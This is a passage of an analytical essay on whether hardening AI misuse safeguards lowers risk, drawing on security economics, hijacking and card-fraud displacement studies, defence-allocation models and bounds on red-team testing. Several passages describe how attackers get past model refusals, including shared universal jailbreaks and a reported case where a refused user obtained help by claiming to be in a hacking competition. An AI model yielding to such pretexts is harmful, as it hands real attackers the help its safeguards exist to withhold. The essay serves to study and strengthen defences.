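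The percentages also depend on every harm being equally bad. If a skilled attacker's harm is ten times as serious as a novice's, the total before hardening is 9 + 100 = 109, and stopping all the novices lowers it by only 8%.

A more detailed version of this calculation appears in the work of Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Their model replaces the fixed 2 hours with a spread of time budgets:

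risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. Safeguards are counted as the time a novice loses getting past them. Suppose a novice needs 10 hours to put a set of questions to an unguarded model, and another 30 hours to get the same questions past the safeguards. Forty hours with the guarded model then give the same chance of success as 10 hours with the unguarded one. The developer estimates the lost time by paying a team of testers to evade the safeguards. To get the marginal risk, it then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

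The model covers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and only attempts that take more than two weeks. It would therefore leave out the skilled attackers who cause all 10 remaining harms in the invented example. It also assumes that novices who run into safeguards keep asking the same AI model the same questions and never switch to a rival's. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that it errs on the side of caution. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

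### The case for the weakest-link rule

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) criticises the traditional model of computer security, in which one defender faces one attacker who keeps trying different attacks until one works or none are left. The defender therefore has to block every attack. Herley quotes a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", under which defenders should expect an intruder to use any available means.

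Some attackers do behave like this. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi et al., 2015) distinguishes "general" attackers from "dedicated" ones, who want to get into one particular system and may look for another way in. A state agency trying to steal one company's model parameters would be a dedicated attacker. If it has years to work and several ways to get in, making one of them take seven hours longer won't stop it.

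The weakest-link rule can hold for unskilled attackers too. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) studies small and medium-sized companies whose attackers buy ready-made tools, which takes much less skill than making them, and can only adjust the settings. The paper still treats a company's defence as only as strong as its weakest target, because the attacker can strike anywhere.

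This argument is particularly strong for language models because jailbreaks can be copied. The seven hours is how long an expert took to find a jailbreak, but using a published one may take minutes. Clymer and colleagues warn that curious users with no harmful aims may find jailbreaks and share them. In the example, a published jailbreak that cut the time back to 10 minutes would bring back all the novices, and the expected harm would return to 19 until the developer fixed the problem. This scenario is plausible, since AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

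A cautious defender might also use the rule without believing that attackers know everything. Abdallah and colleagues point out that it suits a defender who can't predict the attacker's path and so wants to make the most vulnerable one as secure as possible. The rule is appealing when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, because reducing the expected number of pandemics from 19 to 10 would still leave a catastrophe.

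### The case that friction lowers risk

Herley objects that if a defender has to block every attack, as the traditional model holds, then blocking all but one is as bad as blocking none, and almost every security measure is worthless. Yet most internet users ignore most security advice and don't suffer regular harm. The internet had about two billion users when Herley was writing. Even two million criminals would have been outnumbered a thousand to one, so most users could not have faced a persistent attacker of their own.

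Criminals who want money also have to make a profit on average, counting their failed attacks and the cost of finding victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Thieves also need accomplices to pass the money on, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Herley argues that the supply of accomplices limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

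*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the cost of researching each victim. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who put effort into each victim have to find people with more to steal than average. A small extra cost per victim can therefore make a whole type of attack unprofitable, even when each attack is still technically possible.

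This argument applies quite well to fraud. If filters add twenty minutes to each scam message that a criminal wants a model to write, a campaign of a million messages becomes impossible. (A jailbreak that works every time would spread the cost over all the messages and remove most of that protection.)

Herley's argument applies less well to someone who wants a weapon. The condition that an attack must be profitable is for people who want money, and Herley accepts that the traditional model returns if the prize is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. Herley's criminals also have to choose among two billion victims, whereas the many users of a hosted model all face the same safeguards, and one person's discovery can help everyone else. Herley's simpler point that people have limited time and money still applies to those with non-financial motives, such as a would-be poisoner who gives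 up after an evening.

### Who drops out when the price rises

The weakest-link formula fits both cases. Suppose everyone knows every route and finds them all equally useful. Hardening the easiest route raises the effort an attack requires from c₁ to either c₁ + h or c₂, whichever is lower. Attackers drop out if they could manage the old effort but can't manage the new one. With the 5-hour substitute, the effort required rises from 10 minutes to 5 hours, and all 900 novices drop out. With an equally good 1-hour substitute, it rises to 1 hour and nobody drops out.

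The rule correctly limits how far the price can rise, but a limited rise may still be worthwhile. That depends on how many attackers have budgets between the old and new prices and how much harm they would otherwise have done. The traditional model assumes a single attacker with an unlimited budget, so nobody drops out. Herley's model has many attackers who are barely breaking even, so a small rise can drive out a large number.

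The time an attack route takes also depends on what the attacker knows. A substitute that takes 1 hour to use but 3 hours to find takes a newcomer 4 hours, which is more than the novices will spend. Once somebody publishes a guide, it takes them only 1 hour. We need evidence to know how often blocked attackers find another route, because the formulas can't settle that.

The available routes also differ between attackers. Schneier insisted that analysts match the attack tree to the attacker, since a terrorist may be willing to die and a bored graduate student usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. The easiest route can therefore be prompting for a novice, fine-tuning for a machine-learning engineer, and theft for an employee with access to the parameters. Protecting the parameters does nothing against the novice but may stop the employee, so when attackers vary, hardening a route that is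 already difficult for most of them can still lower the total risk.

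## Whether blocked attackers move to another route

How much a measure loses to displacement depends on how many blocked attackers switch and how much harm they then do.

### The net-effect formula

Suppose a measure deters some attempts on the route it protects. The harm those attempts would have done is the measure's gross benefit. A share *d* of the deterred attempts moves to another route, and each moved attempt does *h* times the harm of an average deterred one. The measure then keeps this fraction of its gross benefit:

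1 − d·h

Suppose a filter deters 100 attempts that would have done an average of one unit of harm each. If 40 of them move to another route (d = 0.4) and do an average of 1.5 units each (h = 1.5), they cause 60 units of harm, and the filter's net benefit is 40% of its gross benefit. If all 100 move (d = 1), they cause 150 units of harm, 50 more than without the filter.

The measure breaks even when d = 1/h, where d is the share of blocked attempts that move to another route and h is the harm a moved attack does relative to the original. If a moved attack does 1.5 times the harm, the measure helps as long as fewer than two-thirds of the attempts move. It helps even when all of them move if a moved attack does half the harm.

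*h* has to include the chance of success, so a fallback that does twice the damage but works a quarter as often has an *h* of 0.5. In the earlier example of novices who all switch to a substitute 60% as useful, *d* is 1 and *h* is 0.6, so the filters keep 40% of their benefit against novices.

Counting how many people switch can be misleading, because the ones who do may not be typical. Suppose that of 100 deterred attempts, 90 come from casual users and would have done 0.5 units of harm each, while 10 come from experts and would have done 5.5 units each. If only the experts move, and they do as much harm as before, then d is 0.1 but h is 5.5, so the measure loses 55% of its benefit.

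The formula leaves out diffusion of benefits, which is a fall in attacks that the measure did not target. For example, burglars who notice new locks on a few houses may avoid the whole street. If this extra fall is worth a fraction *b* of the gross benefit, the net benefit is 1 − d·h + b times the gross benefit. A *b* of 0.2 would raise the 40% in the first example to 60%.

### Metal detectors at American airports

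The best-known test of displacement began in January 1973, when US airlines had to start electronically screening all passengers and carry-on luggage for weapons. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted 124 hijackings of American aircraft from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts, and 11 from 1973 to September 1976.

Other things changed at about the same time. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. Cuba had been their usual destination, although the share of hijackers trying to get there had already fallen from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. Hijackings outside the United States also fell, from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 in the following years, so a worldwide fad may have been passing.

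To separate these causes, Landes fitted a statistical model to the years before 1973 and used it to forecast how many hijackings would have followed without universal screening or any further rise in the chance of capture. The forecasts exceeded the actual number by 41 to 67. (The body of the paper gives 41 to 60, and the lowest cost per hijacking matches 60, so the 67 may be an error.) The lower forecasts come from versions of the model that allow for the worldwide trend. Screening added about $194 million to security costs, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking deterred, depending on the forecast and on how much of the reduction is attributed to the Cuban treaty.

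This is good evidence of a large gross benefit. But Landes counted only hijackings, so he couldn't tell whether would-be hijackers did something else instead.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They combined vector autoregression with intervention analysis. Vector autoregression predicts the number of each kind of attack from recent numbers of all the kinds, which can show whether one tends to rise as another falls. Intervention analysis tests whether the level of each kind shifted when a new policy began. After the metal detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside) rose.

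Stronger embassy security had a similar effect. In the long run, barricade missions fell and assassinations rose. In an interview reported in Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explained that attackers went after embassy staff outside the grounds. He also said the metal detectors caused a one-for-one switch to other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings.

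Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, suggest that kidnapping was a close substitute for hijacking because both can bring ransom money, the release of prisoners and a great deal of publicity. They also note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. If the switch was one for one, then d was 1 and h, measured in casualties, was above 1, so the metal detectors did more harm than good.

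Hijackers also found ways around the detectors. Some smuggled plastic guns on board, and in the early 1980s a number of people who wanted to reach Cuba threatened passengers with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. These attackers were still using the hardened route, so their hijackings reduced the gross benefit of the detectors but provide no evidence about *d*.

### Adding up the studies

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 pieces of writing on terrorism and found only seven evaluations with at least moderately rigorous designs. Five of them covered airport security. Lum and colleagues averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

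| Outcome after airport screening | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| All findings combined | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |

Hijackings fell by about 6.25 per period, and other attacks rose by about 6.75. The combined change was too small to distinguish from zero, so these figures don't show that screening was slightly harmful, even though dividing the rise by the fall gives a d·h of 1.08.

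Lum and colleagues' averages, pooled from five studies of terrorism, are too rough to support strong conclusions. Most of the studies used quarterly data, but one used monthly data, so a period isn't always the same length. Some findings count assassinations or bombings, while others count all attacks that killed or wounded someone, so a single attack can appear in both. Four of the five studies drew on versions of the same chronology of terrorism, and Enders and Sandler worked on three of them. Lum and colleagues warn that the findings may not be independent and say they pooled them for illustration only. The averages also count the kidnapping of one person the same as the hijacking of a full aircraft.

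The same evidence can lead to different verdicts depending on which attacks are counted. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime, rates airport screening as "Promising" because it reduced hijackings, but acknowledges that other attacks may have replaced them. Enders, who also counted the other attacks, told Bocchino that defensive policies do little to stop terrorism and that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits instead. Cutting those resources would make every route harder. But the strength of his argument against defensive measures depends on how good the evidence is that attackers replace blocked attacks one for one.

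### Who gave up hijacking

A rise in kidnappings after a fall in hijackings doesn't prove that would-be hijackers became kidnappers. According to Landes, most American hijackers until 1972 wanted a free trip to Cuba, in some cases to escape prosecution. They could not have got there by kidnapping someone.

For *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with especially complete information on 828 that took place before 1986. New attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. But when the researchers separated terrorist from non-terrorist hijackings, they found that the security policies they examined had significantly reduced only the non-terrorist ones.

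Dugan and colleagues did not detect a fall in terrorist hijackings after airports introduced metal detectors. If terrorists did not give up hijacking, something else must explain at least part of the rise in kidnappings. Enders and Sandler did find fewer hijackings in data on terrorism, but that data includes domestic flights diverted to Cuba by people seeking asylum, so it mixes terrorists with other hijackers. Dugan and colleagues, however, may have had too few terrorist hijackings to detect a fall, so their result doesn't show that terrorists ignored the metal detectors.

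*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) came closer to testing what the blocked attackers did next. Hsu and Apel studied only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors, and checked whether those groups changed their methods, targets or weapons. The results were mixed, with displacement to some kinds of attack and diffusion of benefits (a decline in attacks the measure didn't target) for others. They describe displacement as "far from inevitable" and argue that it often depends on the features of the particular attack.

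Later hardening of American targets seems to have caused even less displacement. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed attackers towards American targets abroad. Attacks fell in both places. Most foreign groups hostile to the United States were busy with conflicts at home, and few could mount an operation in a distant country. But the fall abroad may have had other causes, since the United States began a worldwide campaign against terrorist groups in the same months.

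In *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) evaluated the barrier that Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002. They found fewer attacks and, again, little apparent displacement. Safer-Lichtenstein examined US government action against animal-rights and environmental terrorism and found no displacement, but some diffusion of benefits.

Hardening could also leave only the most capable attackers, who would do more damage when they get through. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes a test of this idea on aviation and US diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001. Attacks on the hardened targets did not become deadlier.

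Stopping one attack can also prevent others that would have copied it. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successful ones, but not after a cluster of failures. They also cite Holden's earlier estimate that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful one for ransom led to two. When attackers copy successful attacks, as they do with published jailbreaks, a measure's gross benefit includes the copies it prevents as well as the attempts it stops directly.

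### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have much more data, because burglary and car theft are far more common than hijacking. Perry and colleagues cite a 2009 review in which Guerette examined 206 tests of measures that make crime harder or riskier in particular places. Three-quarters of the measures reduced the crime they targeted.

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects to find out whether crime had moved. This gave them 574 observations, because one project might affect nearby streets, other times of day and other kinds of offence. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amounts. In those studies, when crime moved to nearby places, it tended to rise there by less than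 it fell in the protected area.

The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw some displacement, however small, so it does not estimate *d*, the share of deterred offences that moved. If every project had displaced a tenth of the offences it deterred, displacement would have occurred in all of them, but *d* would be only 0.1.

Researchers can also miss displacement when it spreads thinly. Suppose a project deters 100 burglaries, and all 100 move to a surrounding district that already has 5,000 a year. The district's total rises by 2%, which ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide, so an evaluator might well report no displacement.

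Weisburd and colleagues tried to get round this problem in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006) by designing a study specifically to look for displacement. They studied intensive policing of a drug market and an area of street prostitution in Jersey City. Observers recorded activity in the target areas and the surrounding blocks, and the researchers interviewed offenders. Crime did not simply move to the surrounding blocks, and some of the improvement spread there. The interviews help to explain this, since moving meant losing regular customers and working in unfamiliar territory that might belong to someone else.

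These findings suggest that blocking crime in one place usually doesn't move all of it elsewhere, at least for local crime. They may not apply to attacks on AI models, because street offenders are more tied to a place than attackers are to a chatbot. An attacker can paste the same question into another chatbot, but a drug dealer who changes corners can't take the customers along.

### From shop tills to online card fraud

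Payment fraud is a closer comparison, since a thief can use a stolen card number anywhere that accepts it. A chip makes a card hard to copy and use in a shop, but it doesn't stop a thief from typing the number into a website.

The Federal Reserve measured in-person and remote card fraud as American shops adopted chip cards. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person fraud fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose by more, from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

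Britain switched earlier, so its figures show what happened over a longer period. Shops began introducing chip cards with PINs in late 2003, and most customers had to use a PIN from February 2006. The British payments industry recorded these losses on UK cards, in millions of pounds:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards, including theft from the post | 187 | 64 | 53 |
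| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 48 |
| Purchases online, by phone or by post | 151 | 328 | 227 |
| Identity theft | 37 | 47 | 38 |
| Total | 505 | 610 | 365 |

Fraud with lost and stolen cards fell by £123 million between 2004 and 2008, and remote fraud rose by £177 million. Counterfeiting fell at first, then grew again as criminals used copied magnetic stripes in countries whose shops and cash machines did not yet check the chip. So criminals seem to have moved to remote transactions and to other countries.

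The figures don't measure how much of the remote fraud was displacement. British online shopping grew from about £3.5 billion in 2000 to £41 billion in 2008, nearly twelvefold, while remote card fraud grew about four and a half times. Online fraud would probably have risen even without chips, because there were so many more purchases to exploit. Attributing the whole £177 million to displacement would therefore overstate *d*.

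After 2008, banks and retailers strengthened their checks on online purchases, more countries adopted chips, and total losses dropped below their 2004 level. Someone judging chip cards by the 2008 total would have called them a failure, even though the cards had closed an easy route and left defenders with fewer routes to work on.

### When attackers switch

These cases suggest four conditions under which blocked attackers are likely to move.

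Blocked attackers will move to another route only if it gives them roughly what they wanted from the old one. Kidnapping could replace hijacking for a terrorist group that wanted ransom and publicity, but not for someone who wanted to fly to Cuba. For a card thief, a fraudulent purchase online is as good as one in a shop.

Attackers must also already have the skills to use the new route. Online card fraud uses the same stolen numbers as some other kinds of card fraud, and many groups that could hijack a plane could presumably take hostages elsewhere. Few of the groups in the study by Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall could organise an attack far from home, and the groups did not respond to tighter American security by attacking American targets abroad instead.

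Blocked attackers move to another route only if they can find one with little effort. To move, the offenders in Jersey City would have had to find new customers and learn which streets were safe.

Finally, strongly committed attackers are more likely to keep looking for a way in. Dugan and colleagues' result suggests that security measures deter people with personal motives more readily than terrorists. But commitment alone doesn't determine which route attackers take. Terrorists set on hijacking a plane may look for a weakness in the hardened route, as the smugglers of plastic guns did.

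For AI models, the conditions predict different values of *d* for different switches. Moving from one company's chatbot to another's takes no new skill and little searching, so a person who is refused can try the same words elsewhere within a minute. This should make *d* high if the second chatbot answers such requests and is capable enough. Moving from a chatbot to fine-tuning a downloaded model takes skills that many users lack, so *d* should be much lower among novices, though it would rise quickly if someone published a ready-to-use altered model.

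Someone who wants scam messages can get them from many models, including old ones. Someone who needs help with a difficult step in making a weapon has fewer choices. A user who was only curious may give up.

### What AI developers have seen

Direct evidence of switching comes mostly from threat reports, in which AI developers describe misuse they have found on their own services. In one of the clearest cases, from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Some weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

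OpenAI has also seen banned groups return. Its October 2025 report describes accounts linked to Stop News, a Russian influence operation that the company had disrupted in 2024. The operators were now using ChatGPT partly to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators.

Other attackers stay on the same route and keep trying the model that refused them. In November 2025 Google described a hacker linked to China who asked its Gemini model for help attacking a computer system and got a refusal. The hacker then claimed to be competing in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave useful answers. The case shows that a developer can't assume a refused user has left.

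These cases show that some misusers return or find another way, but we can't estimate *d* from a handful of incidents because nobody knows how many attackers gave up after a refusal or a ban. Using several models doesn't prove displacement either, since that would require evidence that a block caused the switch. Stop News, for example, may have chosen another company's video generator because it made better videos.

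A provider can't tell from its own logs whether blocked attackers moved to another route. Suppose a developer bans 100 people for misuse and later recognises 10 of them behind new accounts. The other 90 may have given up, returned without being recognised, moved to a rival or started running a downloaded model. The old accounts are inactive in all four cases, so anywhere from 0 to 90 of the 100 people could have moved elsewhere.

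Some kinds of switching are also more likely to show up in the logs than others. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against the prime minister had gone ahead when the user came back for help with a report. If the user had left for good and written the report with another model, the refusal would have looked successful. OpenAI also can't see the prompts that Stop News typed into other companies' products.

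Better evidence would require tracking people across services. Providers could compare details of the accounts they ban, although privacy law and commercial caution limit what they can share. Police could examine devices seized from offenders, which may show when a refusal or ban led to a switch. Researchers could also check whether misuse of rival models rises just after one company tightens its filters, if the rivals count misuse in the same way. These methods would still miss some people who switch to private copies of open-weight models.

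Until such evidence exists, a developer can calculate how much the uncertainty matters. If d is between 0 and 0.9, a measure keeps between 10% and 100% of its gross benefit when the alternative is just as harmful (h = 1), and at least 55% when moved attempts do half the harm (h = 0.5). It may therefore be more useful to test how well the alternatives work, which a developer can do in its own laboratory, than to estimate how many people have switched to them.

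## Which route to harden next

A developer that has tested every route still has to decide where to spend its next dollar or hour of staff time, and attackers will respond to that decision. The developer is in effect the leader in what game theorists call a Stackelberg game, where the leader commits to a plan after considering how a follower who sees it will respond.

### The levelling rule

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out how a government should divide a fixed budget among possible targets when terrorists then choose where to strike. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that the government should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

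When parallel routes are equally harmful, the defender therefore spends only on the route most likely to succeed until it is no more likely to succeed than the second. The defender then lowers both routes' chances of success together until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out.

The gain depends on how quickly spending lowers an attacker's chances. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems*, assume that spending x on a step cuts its chance of success from p to p·exp(−κx), where κ measures how effective spending is on that step. If κ is 1, each unit of spending cuts the chance to about 37% of its previous value.

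The three routes from the section on adding up risks have chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the budget is 2 units. Lowering the first route to 0.2 uses ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 units. Splitting the remaining 1.084 equally between the first two routes, 0.542 each, lowers both to 0.2 × exp(−0.542), or about 0.116. The third route gets nothing because it is already below that.

| How the defender spends 2 units | Chances afterwards | Attacker's best chance |
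|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.257, 0.103, 0.051 | 0.257 |
| Everything on the first route | 0.068, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Levelling | 0.116, 0.116, 0.1 | 0.116 |

The third route would start to receive money only if the budget exceeded about 2.3 units.

With this formula, levelling is also the best plan against an attacker who tries every route and against one who picks at random, because an extra unit of spending always reduces the attacker's chance most on the route where that chance is highest. This fails if money works better on some routes than on others. If it worked half as well on the second route, levelling would put 0.72 units there instead of 0.54, and the attacker's best chance would be 0.139. But the best plan against an attacker who picks at random would then spend less on the second route than before.

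Real measures also come in fixed sizes. If the only one available for the second route cost 1.5 units, the developer would do better to spend everything on the first, because the leftover 0.5 would only lower the first route to 0.30. Fielder and colleagues use a "knapsack" method to find the best set of whole purchases that fits a budget. They also count indirect harms, such as slower work and staff finding ways round a control. For a biology filter, these would include refusing legitimate researchers.

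Powell's 2007 paper also considers spending on border defence or intelligence, which can protect every target at once. The case for such measures grows stronger as more routes reach the same level. When two routes are level, spending has to be divided between them, so a measure that covers both is better value if it is more than half as effective per unit of spending as a measure that covers one. With ten level routes, the threshold falls to a tenth. Oruganti and colleagues derive a similar condition for a step that several attack paths share. The DNA screening described in the first section could therefore be worth funding even if it were much easier to evade than a filter on one model.

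### When to leave a route open

Levelling assumes that all successful attacks are equally bad and that the defender knows what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops both assumptions and finds that the defender should sometimes leave a target undefended, and sometimes refuse extra protection even when it is free.

Bier (2005), in an earlier summary also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, explains why a target can be "too secure". An attacker multiplies each target's value to them by the chance of success and picks the target with the highest result, so protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely. The targets can also be different kinds of attack on the same city, which resembles the problem of routes into an AI system.

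Suppose a successful attack through a monitored route does 1 unit of harm, because the provider soon notices it. A successful attack through an unmonitored route does 10 units. Attacks succeed 50% of the time through the monitored route and 20% of the time through the unmonitored one. Attackers' preferences vary, and they split between the routes in proportion to these success rates, so five in seven choose the monitored route. The expected harm per attempt is 5/7 × 0.5 × 1 + 2/7 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.93. If the developer cuts the monitored route's success rate to 5%, four in five attackers choose the unmonitored route, and the expected harm rises to 1.61.

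The example assumes that every blocked attacker tries something else. To allow for some giving up, Bier has attackers act only if the expected reward outweighs the drawbacks of attacking, such as the risk of retaliation. When those drawbacks are already very large, extra defences add little because few people would have attacked anyway. Bier's example is allied countries, which spend little on defending themselves against each other.

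Leaving routes undefended makes the most sense when the budget is small and some routes matter far more than others. It can also make sense when there are very many similar targets. If an attacker is equally likely to choose any of them, each target is less likely to need its protection as the number of targets grows, but protecting it costs just as much. In the levelling example, dividing 2 units among 100 equally promising routes would lower the attacker's best chance by only 2%. Bier suggests that defenders in this position try to raise the cost of mounting any attack.

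Attackers who want money stop when attacking is no longer profitable. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) study an attacker who pays c for each independent attempt and gains G from a success. Attacking stops being profitable when the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − exp(−c/G), which is about 0.095 for a prize of 10 and a cost of 1. The levelled routes, at 0.116, would still attract such an attacker, but raising the budget from 2 units to 2.45 would bring all three routes down to 0.095.

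Before that point, better defences can lead to more attempts. With the same prize and cost, Ebel and Mitra's attacker makes about 1.9 attempts when each has a 75% chance of success and 3.7 when each has a 24% chance. The overall chance of a breach still falls, from 93% to 63%. A rise in jailbreak attempts after a developer strengthens its filters therefore doesn't by itself show that the filters have failed.

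### Waiting for attackers to show the weak point

Levelling requires a fairly good idea of which route is easiest. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, ask what a defender should do without that knowledge. Their defender faces 25 threats and can pay for a defence that blocks each one. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest threat still open, if it is profitable. The attacker knows the true costs, but the defender has only estimates.

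The comparison is between a defender who must buy all defences at the start and one who can add more after seeing attacks. In the table, σ is the amount of error in the defender's estimates, and the return is the gain as a percentage of security spending.

| σ | Defences, one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Return | Initial defences, can buy later | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
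| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With perfect knowledge, the defender blocks 11 threats, presumably because those are the ones that cost the attacker no more than the $25,000 at stake in each attack. A defender who can buy only once adds an extra defence as insurance when slightly uncertain, but buys nothing when very uncertain, since the money would probably go to the wrong defences. A defender who can buy later starts with fewer defences and learns from attacks what needs fixing. At σ = 1, this defender suffers more attacks but earns a higher return than the one who buys only once. Böhme and Moore conclude that a breach can be a side effect of a sensible strategy, although large up-front costs make early protection more attractive at moderate levels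 of uncertainty.

Waiting for an attack before making repairs makes sense here because each attack destroys only 2.5% of the value of a $1 million asset. Suppose one of ten routes is weak, the defender can't tell which, and each repair costs 1 unit. Fixing all ten in advance costs 10 units. Waiting costs one repair plus the damage from one attack, so it is cheaper if that damage is less than 9 units. A bank can accept some card fraud as a way to find its weak route, but an AI developer can't accept a biological attack for that purpose, because a later repair doesn't help the people already harmed.

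Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. Most of the damage from a weapon would fall on people other than the developer, so waiting could look rational to the developer and still be terrible for everyone else.

Testers can find the weak point without waiting for a real attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds testing to the iterated weakest link model by treating security work before a product's release as spending that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs.

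### How long testers need to find every attack

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated testing and repair can protect an AI system completely. They start with a fixed list of N attacks and assume that testers have at least a chance ε of finding each attack that still works in every round, that the developer successfully repairs whatever the testers find before the next round, and that later updates never undo a repair.

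The result follows from looking at one attack at a time. It escapes discovery in a given round with a chance of at most 1 − ε, so it is still open after t rounds with a chance of at most (1 − ε)^t. The rounds don't have to be independent, because ε is the minimum chance of discovery whatever happened earlier. The chance that at least one of the N attacks remains can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

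P(any attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

Suppose there are 100 attacks, ε is 0.05, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that none is left. Since (1 − ε)^t is never more than exp(−εt), it is enough to run ln(N/0.05)/ε rounds:

ln(100/0.05)/0.05 = 7.60/0.05 ≈ 152.02

That means 153 full rounds. (This shortcut is slightly cautious. The original bound falls below 5% after 149.)

The number of attacks seems to matter little if testers keep a 5% chance of finding each one in every round. By the same formula, a million attacks would then take only 337 rounds. If testers instead tried one attack per round, chosen at random from the whole list, ε would be 1/N. The formula would then give 761 rounds for 100 attacks and about 17 million rounds for a million attacks.

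### Whether language models meet the conditions

Majumdar and Chavan prove what follows from their assumptions but do not test those assumptions on a language model. As they note, paraphrases are an obvious problem. If every rewording of a prompt counts as a separate attack, the list of attacks becomes enormous and the chance of finding any particular one becomes tiny.

Hardening goes much faster when each repair stops a whole family of related prompts. Suppose again that testers try one of 100 attacks at random in each round. If every repair stops only the attack they found, they need about 519 rounds on average to clear the list. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair stops an entire family, the average drops to about 29 rounds. If repairs sometimes fail, the process takes longer but still finishes, provided they don't undo earlier ones. But the developer has to establish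 that a repair covers the whole family, and nobody can list every member of a family of prompts in ordinary language.

The minimum chance of discovery is harder to guarantee. It has to hold for every attack on the list, including those that no tester would think of. An attack that testers have no chance of finding stays open forever, and their records will make it look as if nothing is left to find. Even when the chance is above zero, it can shrink too quickly as a company moves its testers to other work. If the chance of finding an attack is 1/4 in the first round, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, testers have a 50% chance of never finding it. New jailbreaks keep appearing after repairs, as the section on hosted models will show.

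A model's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single refusal after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a prompt still works in 1 of every 100 attempts on average, a tester needs 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The developer therefore has to decide what failure rate counts as repaired and run enough tests to support the claim that the repair meets it.

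Later training creates a more serious problem. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt a model's safety training, which would break the assumption that repairs last. Suppose that in each round, testers have a 5% chance of finding each open attack, as before, but each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening. The share of attacks that are open will eventually settle at about 2%, and more rounds won't reduce it further. If the chance of reopening is 1%, the share will settle at about 17%.

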